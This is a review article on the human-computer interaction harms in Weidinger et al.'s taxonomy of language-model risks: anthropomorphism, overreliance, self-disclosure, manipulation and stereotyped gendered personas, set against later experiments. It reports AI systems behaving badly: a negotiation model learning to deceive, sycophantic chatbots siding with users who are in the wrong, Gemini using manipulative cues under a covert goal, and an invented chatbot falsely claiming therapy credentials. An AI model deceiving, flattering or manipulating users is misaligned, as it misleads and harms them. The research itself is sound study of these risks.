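# Human-Computer Interaction Harms in Weidinger et al.'s Taxonomy: Anthropomorphism, Manipulation and Stereotyped Personas

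## What the taxonomy predicted about conversational agents

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Most chatbots now run on language models. They are a kind of conversational agent, a system that exchanges messages or speech with a user. In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published a long survey of the harms that language models might cause, with one part about conversational agents. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) predicted that people would treat these agents as human-like and rely on them where that was unsafe. It also predicted that the agents would create new ways to extract private information and manipulate people, and that their personas would reinforce stereotypes. The researchers finished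 the work in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the laboratories had talked to a powerful conversational agent.

A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato et al., 2022), followed in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Weidinger and colleagues drew up the list by holding workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers to look for risks, including ones that nobody had yet seen. They then checked for gaps with a literature review covering computer science, philosophy, policy papers and news articles. Both versions contain 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic speech, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and environmental and economic harm.

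Weidinger and colleagues label each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Researchers have already documented the observed risks in language models. They have not yet documented the anticipated ones, but Weidinger and colleagues think these are likely enough to deserve attention, and expected more of them to be observed over time.

The taxonomy also covered only language models as such and left out risks that depend on a specific application, such as those of psychotherapy chatbots. It made an exception for general conversational agents, which was hard to avoid because the risks of talking to a system depend on having a system to talk to. But the fifth area still excluded the specific applications where one would expect the worst of these harms, including therapy. The taxonomy also did not weigh the benefits of conversational agents against the risks.

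Later research still uses the category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has an area called human-computer interaction. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, shares the survey's definition of "overreliance and unsafe use". That definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which the original taxonomy barely discussed.

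### The four predictions

Weidinger and colleagues predict that an agent's skill at conversation can lead users to overrely on it. Because people are used to conversing with other people, they may anthropomorphize an agent that converses well, attributing to it human traits such as empathy or a lasting identity. Weidinger and colleagues argue that users who do this will overestimate what the agent can do. If it sounds understanding, they assume that it can take their perspective and reason things through. They then accept its output or advice where that is wrong, or where the system is unfit for the task. Even users who know that the agent is a machine can respond to it socially, a reaction known as mindless anthropomorphism, so overreliance doesn't require mistaking the agent for a person.

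The privacy prediction is about self-disclosure, which means telling a system private facts, opinions or feelings. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate it with an invented exchange in which a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the agent replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. Answering this friendly question reveals emotional data that a recipe website would not normally collect. The agent's operator could use this data for surveillance or to build an addictive product.

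Weidinger et al. think users would answer partly because they give a human-like agent the trust they would give a person. But the paper also offers nearly the opposite reason, that the agent is not a person, belongs to no social circle and so cannot judge anyone. It quotes Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health company Woebot, who argued that removing the human removes the stigma. Both reasons are plausible, but together they make the prediction rather hard to refute, since people who confide more in an obviously artificial agent would fit it about as well as people who confide more in a human-like one.

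The taxonomy does not distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and its prediction about manipulation needs that distinction. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and much of it is harmless, such as a doctor explaining why a patient should stop smoking. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. Weidinger and colleagues discuss nudging and manipulation together, and they quote two slightly different definitions of nudging. The broader one covers any way of arranging choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or much altering the incentives, while the narrower one covers only the use of flaws in human judgement. A chatbot that lists the healthiest dinner first is nudging by the broader definition but perhaps not by the narrower one. Weidinger and colleagues describe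 the mechanism more clearly than they define the terms. Whoever steers a conversation decides which themes come up and how to frame them, and the other party may not notice. An agent could use that position to change what a user believes, or to lead the user towards subjects that bring out more private information.

The taxonomy predicted that conversational agents could reinforce stereotypes even when users do not misplace trust in them. A developer may give an assistant a woman's name or voice, or the model may refer to itself as female, while its job is to carry out orders. In an invented example, a user asks "Jannine" to reserve a table and gets the reply "your wish is my command". When many products follow this pattern, they present the role of assistant as female. This is a representational harm, which means that it depicts a social group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. An agent's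 vocabulary, name or product description can also stereotype an ethnic group. This was the only prediction about conversational agents that Weidinger et al. labelled as observed, mainly because of audits of commercial voice assistants.

The 2021 taxonomy treated disclosure and manipulation as a single risk but described it inconsistently. The overview table mentioned only private information, while the heading of the detailed discussion mentioned nudging and manipulation. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues split them into separate anticipated risks, which was an improvement because an agent can do either without the other. They also moved mindless anthropomorphism, which had helped to explain why people would rely on agents too much, and used it to explain how an agent could influence people who know exactly what it is.

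### A worked example: the chatbot therapist

To illustrate overreliance, Weidinger and colleagues invented a user who feels anxious and sad, thinks they need therapy or a friend, and asks the agent for help. The agent agrees at once, says it is "a fully qualified CBT practitioner" (cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment), and asks when the user feels anxious.

The reply resembles a therapist's opening. It uses the first person, sounds willing and ends with a question that a clinician would ask. A user who takes these cues at face value will believe that the agent has empathy and will remember them in the next conversation. They may then describe their symptoms and follow whatever advice the agent gives, with no trained person there to catch bad advice. The milder outcome is disappointment when the agent can't do what its manner suggested. A worse one is that the user puts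 off seeing a real therapist. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) includes delayed help-seeking among the harms that ethicists now discuss.

The last step concerns who is blamed if the user comes to harm. Someone who thinks of the agent as having intentions and an identity may hold it responsible, as they would a careless therapist. Weidinger and colleagues call this an accountability shift, in which attention moves from the company that built and released the system to the system itself, which cannot pay damages or change its own design. This confusion benefits the developer, whether or not the developer intended it.

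The example mixes two problems. The claim to be qualified is false, and it could mislead even a reader who doesn't anthropomorphise the agent, just as a fake certificate on an office wall could. That problem belongs with the taxonomy's misinformation risks. An agent that claims no credentials but still wins too much trust by its manner would be a better test of the prediction.

### What the predictions rested on

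Weidinger and colleagues admitted that research on how people interact with powerful agents was sparse, partly because researchers in the field had little access to them. They drew on studies of older technology.

For mindless anthropomorphism, Weidinger et al. cite Kim and Sundar (2012), *Anthropomorphism of computers*, and describe it as finding that people gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots. The experiment actually used a health website. Kim and Sundar varied whether the site had a human-like agent and how interactive it was, then tested whether people consciously believed the site was human-like or judged it in human terms without thinking. They found evidence of the unthinking response, with implications for how credible people thought the site's information was. This supports the first link in the chain but not the last, unsafe reliance, because people can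 find a website credible without relying on it unsafely. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) also describe the research on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism drives people's social responses to technology as mixed.

The evidence on disclosure came closer to the prediction. In a 2019 experiment, people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. But the human-like chatbot had no such advantage over an ordinary website, which people rated as no less human-like. The difference between the chatbots may therefore be due as much to the stilted one putting people off as to the human-like one encouraging them to disclose. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, another experiment, found that a human-like conversational style raised users' reported tendency to disclose, and that this tendency was higher when the chatbot's appearance and style matched.

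Another study that Weidinger and colleagues cite on privacy is mostly about advertising. In *Chatbot advertising effectiveness*, Van den Broeck, Zarouali and Poels (2019) had 245 Facebook users aged 18 to 35 book cinema tickets through a scripted chatbot called Cinebot. The participants then read a description of a message the bot might send on the day of the film, offering them snacks, and rated how distracting, forced and intrusive it was. Those who had found Cinebot more helpful and useful rated the message as less intrusive, and these two perceptions together accounted for about 22% of the variation in the ratings. Weidinger and colleagues took this to suggest that people accept more intrusion on their privacy from an agent that seems competent. But no one in the study gave up private information in return for good service. Everyone also used the same version of the bot, so the result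 is a correlation, and people who like chatbots in general may have rated both the bot and its message more favourably.

For deception, the taxonomy cites *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which trained small neural networks to bargain in English over a pool of books, hats and balls. Each side had its own hidden values for the items, adding up to ten points. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One network then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator. After each negotiation, training made its word choices more likely if it had scored above its running average and less likely if it had scored below. No part of this training addressed honesty. In some of the resulting dialogues, the model feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to it so that it could later concede it.

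This is good evidence that a system rewarded only for an outcome can develop deceptive moves that nobody designed, but weaker evidence that such a system could manipulate people. The strongest version beat the imitator by an average of 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people who had been told they were dealing with other humans, it led by only 4.6 to 4.2. These opponents also often refused to agree, and only 57% of their negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the plain imitator.

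Even the "observed" label on stereotyping needs a qualification. Weidinger and colleagues reserved the label for risks already seen in language models, but the audits behind it covered commercial voice assistants, and they say that most dialogue products of the time did not run on language models. Researchers had observed stereotyping in the design of these products, and it was reasonable to guess that language models would inherit it.

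All four predictions were therefore arguments by analogy. People had reacted socially to a figure on a website and to a scripted bot, and language models converse far better than either, so people would presumably react to them at least as strongly. That last step is the most doubtful. A more fluent agent may strengthen the social response, but it may also be right more often, which would justify some of the extra reliance. People who use a chatbot every day may also stop noticing cues that impressed volunteers using one for the first time. Weidinger et al. asked for research on whether the effects would carry over.

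### Mitigations, recommender systems and a missing risk

Weidinger and colleagues discuss remedies for the fifth area only briefly. They suggest penalising or filtering certain outputs, such as an agent's references to a "self", and designing products carefully, for example by giving an assistant a non-gendered voice or many different voices. They regard stereotyped personas as one of the easier problems, because a product team can fix its own persona without waiting for a change in policy. Filtering looks less promising against overreliance because it works on one output at a time, while *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) locates the harm in the pattern of a long interaction, where each reply may be warm and appropriate on its own.

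The 2021 version also compares conversational agents to recommender systems, a comparison that is more convincing now than it probably was then. Recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a streaming site, often aim to increase engagement, and researchers had linked them to excessive use, polarisation and lower well-being. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a developer could optimise a conversational agent for the same measures and get the same results. A badly chosen target could therefore lead to harm even if neither the agent nor the company intended it.

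The fifth area has no entry for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than give accurate answers or good advice, though a reader in 2026 will look for one. The closest idea is the "yea-sayer effect", Dinan and colleagues' term for an agent going along with a harmful stereotype that the user has brought up. (When the agent brings it up, they call it the "instigator effect".) Weidinger et al. apply the idea only to stereotypes. They could have made a wider prediction, since an agent built to please could be expected to agree with its user about medicine or money too.

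### From overreliance to attachment

Two years later, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who both co-wrote the taxonomy, returned to the subject with three new colleagues. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) keeps the chain from human-like cues to harm but adds two intermediate mechanisms, trust and emotional attachment. The paper does not object to trust that matches what a system can do, but it warns against trust that grows out of a feeling of closeness, because that feeling does not show whether the advice is good. Attachment fills the largest gap in the original taxonomy, which said little about people who come to love or need an agent. Such attachments are central to companion chatbots, which are agents designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support.

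The paper is also more exact about the cues. It lists 19 features, including saying "I", remembering personal details, claiming a past, declaring affection for the user and claiming to be lonely when the user is away. Developers choose some of these, such as a name or a voice. Others come unplanned from the training text, so product design alone will not remove them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used data contained statements that would make a machine sound falsely human, such as having cried at a film.

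Their near-term harms include the earlier ones of privacy loss, overreliance and manipulation, but they define manipulation more broadly. They argue that a user who defers to a beloved companion has lost some autonomy, even if neither the system nor its developer meant to steer anyone. That stretches the word, since influence without any aim is not persuasion in the ordinary sense, though the user's loss may be just as real. One harm they add is a false sense of responsibility, where users feel guilty for neglecting an agent's supposed needs. It is a counterpart to the accountability shift, since people who treat an agent as someone to blame may also treat it as someone to look after.

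Weidinger et al. also describe longer-term risks, which they call hypothetical. People might withdraw from one another and end up dissatisfied with what replaces human company. Assistants might say only what pleases users, which they call "sycophancy" and link to the yea-sayer effect, extended here to a user's opinions in general.

Akbulut and colleagues propose that agents always disclose that they are AI, that developers add small obstacles such as a delay before advice appears, and that risky conversations go to human professionals. Disclosure has some support, since labelling health messages as AI-written made people less willing to endorse them. But it is not enough if mindless anthropomorphism is real, because people then keep responding socially to a system they know is artificial. Questionnaires are similarly limited because users may not notice their own overreliance, so Akbulut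 and colleagues also ask for experiments that record what people do and studies that follow them over time.

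## Randomised experiments on human-like, agreeable and persuasive chatbots

The taxonomy makes causal predictions about trust, disclosure and influence. Surveys of chatbot users cannot settle them, because people who are already lonely or trusting may seek out friendlier chatbots. Randomly assigning people to chatbots avoids this problem, and by 2026 researchers had run several such experiments with language models, some lasting weeks.

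### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to it once and answered more questions a month later. The chatbot's manner ranged from cold and formal to what the researchers call relationship-seeking, where it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences it could not have had and showed an interest in the user's life.

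Kirk and colleagues controlled this "dose" with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of numbers, v, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. An activation a becomes a + λv, where λ sets the strength. To find v, the team used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made them less probable. In the trials they applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

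Users can override a written instruction to be friendly, though giving one would have been simpler than steering the model. In simulated chats, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale but barely changed the steered model.

Each week, participants rated statements about the chatbot from 0 to 100. Those with a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) scored 6.04 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) on separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over). They also scored 2.71 points higher on reliance, 2.47 on self-disclosure and 10.34 on feeling understood. The relationship-avoiding models were deliberately cold, so the difference between a warm model and an ordinary one may well be smaller.

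The reliance score combines two statements, that the user wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. It does not measure overreliance, because someone who followed good advice would score as high as someone who followed bad advice. Participants did not find the warm models more helpful, though, which hints that they relied on them for some other reason.

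The disclosure score is similarly limited, because it measures how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts, not what they shared. It averaged 68 out of 100 across all the models, including the coldest. Weidinger et al. suggest both that people confide in a chatbot because it seems human and that they do so because a machine cannot judge them. The average fits the second suggestion at least as well as the first. The topic mattered more than the chatbot's manner. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional lives and half to discuss UK policy, and the emotional conversations raised disclosure by 6.66 points and reliance by 8.61.

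Attachment, engagement and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the model put people off somewhat, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28, and that newer models score higher than older ones.

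The appeal of the warm models faded. In the first session participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points, partly because ratings of the cold models rose. Separation distress rose with every model, slightly faster with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" growing without "liking", as it can in addiction, and they class 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency. "Dependency" seems too strong a word, because "wanting" here was a weekly rating of sadness, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The one behavioural test also gave mixed results. At the end 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but on average people with warm models were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold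 ones.

Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model had no discernible effect, good or bad, on psychosocial health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. It did change how people thought about AI. Participants with warm models saw them as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and their belief that AI systems really are conscious was about 5 points higher. A single conversation had no such effect on belief. These changes in perception support the first link in the taxonomy's chain, from human-like cues to human-like attributions.

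The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In separate tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to a chatbot that agrees with its user.

### Wrong answers and word games

Researchers can detect overreliance only if they know when the chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a human right. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong. Roughly half of the chatbots had a warm style and the rest a neutral one. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

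People with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them. Some people checked every time and others never did. This result is closer to the taxonomy's original prediction than that of Kirk et al.'s trial, since a human-like manner led people to accept false output. But the study was small, and participants earned ten pence per question answered, which gave them little reason to check. People may be more careful about a medical dose than about trivia.

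Comparing warm chatbots with cold ones also cannot show whether chatbots are unusually hard to give up, because that requires a comparison with something other than a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

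Guingrich and Graziano predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and they followed participants for four weeks after the trial to see who kept chatting or playing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the games were more habit-forming. De Freitas argues that AI companions provoke unusually strong attachment, but counts this result against the idea that they are inherently addictive.

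The result is compatible with Kirk et al.'s, because a warm chatbot can be harder to leave than a cold one but easier to leave than a word game. Kirk et al. also asked mostly about feelings and intentions, while the follow-up looked at continued use. But both trials recruited members of the public through an online panel, and people who choose a companion for themselves may become more attached to it than these participants did.

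The Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think that anthropomorphism is the mechanism through which chatbots affect people's social lives. But they did not randomly assign how human-like the chatbot seemed, so the finding is a correlation. Their measure of the effect's size counted helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

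### Chatbots that take the user's side

Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the taxonomy, has since studied sycophancy, which the taxonomy did not list as a risk. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advice-givers, mostly Reddit users whose answers had won the most votes. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

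This difference is in percentage points, not relative terms. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the underlying counts for about 3,000 requests for advice. Among answers that took a clear position, 39% of those from people approved of what the asker had done or planned to do, compared with 77% to 94% of those from the models, or about 87% on average. In relative terms, the models were on average more than twice as likely to approve.

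These percentages exclude answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which made up more than half of the answers from every model and from people. Across all answers, people disapproved about 19% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o about 2%. Much of the gap therefore comes from how rarely the models objected. Even in 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time on average.

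Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove of what they had done.

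After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 points on repair. Participants still trusted the approving chatbot more, by 6% to 9%, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that trains its models on what users prefer could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to.

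The experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live study, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may be because criticism made people more contrite. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so the approving chatbot may sometimes have been right. The imagined disputes better support the claim that sycophancy distorts judgement, because a crowd's verdict gave some standard for comparison.

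Cheng and colleagues also tested whether human-likeness mattered. They wrote the replies to the imagined disputes in a warm, friendly style and in a machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the source more when they thought it was a person, but the approving reply swayed them equally in both cases.

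This fits poorly with the taxonomy's prediction that human-likeness makes people accept bad advice. Yazan et al.'s warm chatbot did have that effect on factual questions, but on personal conflicts, people seem to accept bad advice because it agrees with them, whether it appears to come from a person or an AI. If so, telling users that they are talking to an AI would do little to protect them.

### Manipulation on instruction

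*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which has Laura Weidinger as one of its two senior authors, is the largest experiment on manipulation. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by trying to get round a person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person believes or does something against their own interests. If a chatbot uses groundless fear to put someone off a sound investment, that is process harm even if they still buy it.

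Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, they read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- In the "explicit steering" condition, they talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear.
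- In the "non-explicit steering" condition, Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to use such cues, and it had orders not to deceive.

Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by donating part of their bonus to what they believed was a real campaigning organisation.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's responses contained at least one manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, explicit steering was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but no better at reversing opinions or at getting people to invest their bonus. In health, explicit steering reversed more opinions than non-explicit steering or the cards, while non-explicit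 steering was worse than the cards at strengthening existing opinions. The frequency of manipulative cues therefore did not consistently predict success.

Some of the successes may not be manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind in the intended direction, including one brought about by a good argument. They call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not reliably predict results in another.

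Both AI conditions gave the model a covert goal, so the study does not measure how often an assistant without one manipulates people. The 8.8% figure shows that a model given a side to argue can produce manipulative cues without being asked to. The negotiating networks that learned to feign interest in worthless items were an early example of this.

### Open and covert persuasion

Chatbots can be very persuasive when they argue a case directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the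 topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

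The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This looks more like persuasion by argument than manipulation, although people can hardly check every claim in a 300-word reply.

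Weidinger et al. worried that an agent might choose the themes and framing of a conversation without the user noticing. Hackenburg et al.'s policy experiments do not test this, because the whole conversation was about the policy and the AI argued for one side. In Akbulut et al.'s experiments, Gemini had a covert goal, but participants had also come to discuss the topic it was trying to sway them on.

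An agent that had to hide its aim in everyday chats might well be less persuasive, because it would have to wait for the subject to come up and could not supply the mass of information that seems to give AI its advantage. But people could not choose to avoid its influence, as they can with an openly persuasive chatbot, because they would not know about it.

Influence that people do not notice may work better when it pushes them the way they already lean. When participants in Cheng et al.'s experiments wrote down their impressions of the chatbot, about 7% of those with the approving version called it objective or unbiased without being asked, almost the same as the 8% of those with the disapproving version. Participants do not seem to have seen the approval as bias, but it still made them less willing to apologise.

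## Tests of models and products, including gendered assistants

Researchers can also test a conversational agent without recruiting users. They send it a fixed set of messages and record the replies, or they examine the voice, name and description that its maker chose. Such tests show what agents say, how often they say it and how companies present them. They cannot show whether agents harm users, because a troubling reply may have no effect on the person who reads it. This limitation matters less for stereotypes than for the other predictions, since a representational harm lies partly in the depiction.

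### Why critics object to female assistants

Two audits of voice assistants were the main evidence for the stereotype prediction. The better-known one, *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), was written by West, Kraut and Chew for the UN agency UNESCO and its partner EQUALS. Its title was the reply that Apple's assistant Siri gave to users who called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but West and colleagues thought the assistant was still submissive. They also estimated that sexually explicit comments made up 5% of all interactions with assistants, a conservative figure according to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*. The other audit, *It Sounds Like A Woman* (2019) by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, examined five South Korean assistants. Weidinger et al. report that all five had female voices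 and described themselves as beautiful.

One objection, which the taxonomy took up, is that these products link the role of assistant with women. In a passage quoted by Digital Trends, West and colleagues write that a voice assistant "holds no power of agency beyond what the commander asks of it". It also answers however rude the command is. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice, so people who use these products may hear a woman's voice obeying them many times a day.

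The objectification argument starts from the fact that an assistant is a tool someone owns and uses. If it has a woman's name and voice and flirts when users insult it, it presents a woman as an instrument for other people's purposes, who cannot refuse or leave. Abercrombie and colleagues argue in *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) that young, subservient female personas can lead to real-world abuse of women, and that the problem gets worse as the systems sound more human.

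Blakemore (2024) reports in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* that companies defend their choice by saying most people prefer a woman's voice. That explains the choice but doesn't answer the objection, because the preference may come from the same stereotype.

The audits are good evidence of how assistants depict women, but they don't show that the depiction changes how users treat women. None of the newer studies below measured that effect either. People who insult Siri may already have treated women badly, so their insults don't show that the assistant changed how they treat women. A 2020 conference paper by Weisman and Janardhanan examined a related question about gendered voice assistants and how managers perceive help from subordinates. But the claim that female personas cause real-world abuse still rests mostly on argument.

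### Flirtatious voices and masculine chatbots

Companies now sell synthetic voices as products. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, tested ten voices from the library of ElevenLabs, a large supplier. Six came from categories called "flirt", "flirty" and "temptress", and four were presenters or narrators. The 120 listeners, all in the US or Canada, chose three adjectives from a list of 36 for each recording. The flirtatious voices read both the company's suggestive scripts and a neutral passage that speech researchers use, which separates the effect of the voice from that of the words.

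With the suggestive scripts, 57% of the adjectives listeners chose for the female voices were sexual, compared with 46% for the male voices. With the neutral passage, the figures fell to 36% and 18%. The drop was smaller for the female voices, perhaps because of their breathiness and sighs. Across all the recordings, listeners more often chose dominant and positive words for male voices and submissive and sexual words for female ones.

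ElevenLabs offers equal numbers of male and female personas in these categories, so counting voices alone would not have revealed a problem. But the experiment used only three flirtatious voices of each gender. Its list of "submissive" adjectives also included "awkward" and "anxious", so a voice that sounded badly acted could have scored as submissive.

Ross and colleagues also provide evidence on ethnic stereotypes, which few studies have examined. ElevenLabs described three of the six flirtatious voices as French or Mediterranean, while the informative voices had neutral or professional American accents. The accents were not always convincing, and one listener thought a supposedly French voice was Irish.

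Text chatbots, by contrast, seem to come across as masculine by default. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 US adults each held five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A hidden instruction told the model how masculine or feminine to be, on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). Participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated its gender on the same scale. Chatbots told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Fadaei and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people perceived ChatGPT as male more often than female.

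The models followed gender stereotypes, writing longer replies with "aww" and "sweetie" under feminine instructions and shorter, more direct ones under masculine instructions. Participants who recognised the stereotypes did not necessarily like them, and some found the feminine style infantilising and the masculine style rude. However, participants had to rate the chatbot's gender after every chat, and people who are not asked to do so may not think about it at all.

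These results suggest that people do not always think of an "assistant" as female. If they imagine a capable text chatbot as slightly male and a flirtatious voice as submissive and female, the products still reflect stereotypes, but different ones from those in the 2019 audits.

### Would neutral or varied voices help?

West and colleagues wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore "genderless" voices, as MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes says UN study* reports. Weidinger et al. made a similar suggestion and thought the problem was fairly easy to fix.

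Companies could change a product's persona more easily when each product had only one. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes the different ways companies now set an agent's character. Anthropic trains its models towards a written set of values, ChatGPT has preset styles, and other products have sliders for individual traits. On the companion apps Character.ai and Kindroid, users can write the character's definition or backstory. A company can still change its own defaults, but it can't redesign the millions of characters its users wrote.

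Neutrality is also difficult to achieve. Fadaei et al.'s result suggests that people hear a nominally neutral style as slightly masculine, though the difference was small. Ross and colleagues found only one gender-neutral persona in their first look through the ElevenLabs categories, an "androgynous, ageless being" called "The abyssal echo".

Brennan and Cheong encountered another problem with varied voices. A team building an agent to host events had given it a male voice, and a faculty member asked for a female alternative. If the two agents behaved identically, organisers would in effect be choosing only whether they wanted a man or a woman in the role. People might also hear different personalities in agents that behaved the same. An exploratory study by Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*,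 found that 388 participants could tell an extroverted synthetic voice from an introverted one when both were female, but not consistently when both were male. The study used only one voice of each type.

Brennan and Cheong propose giving the second agent a distinct character, so that people would choose an agent by its behaviour. They admit that this could be worse, because a team might make the female agent warmer and more deferential, which would build the stereotype into its behaviour as well as its voice. They suggest checking for this by changing only the gender in an agent's description and measuring whether its behaviour changes.

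A simple voice menu at least avoids presenting assistants as women to every user. It is reasonable to object that if most people prefer female voices, a free choice will recreate much of the old pattern, but this doesn't rule out a menu. A company could avoid the problem by assigning the first voice at random and letting users change it.

### Why warmth can make a model less reliable

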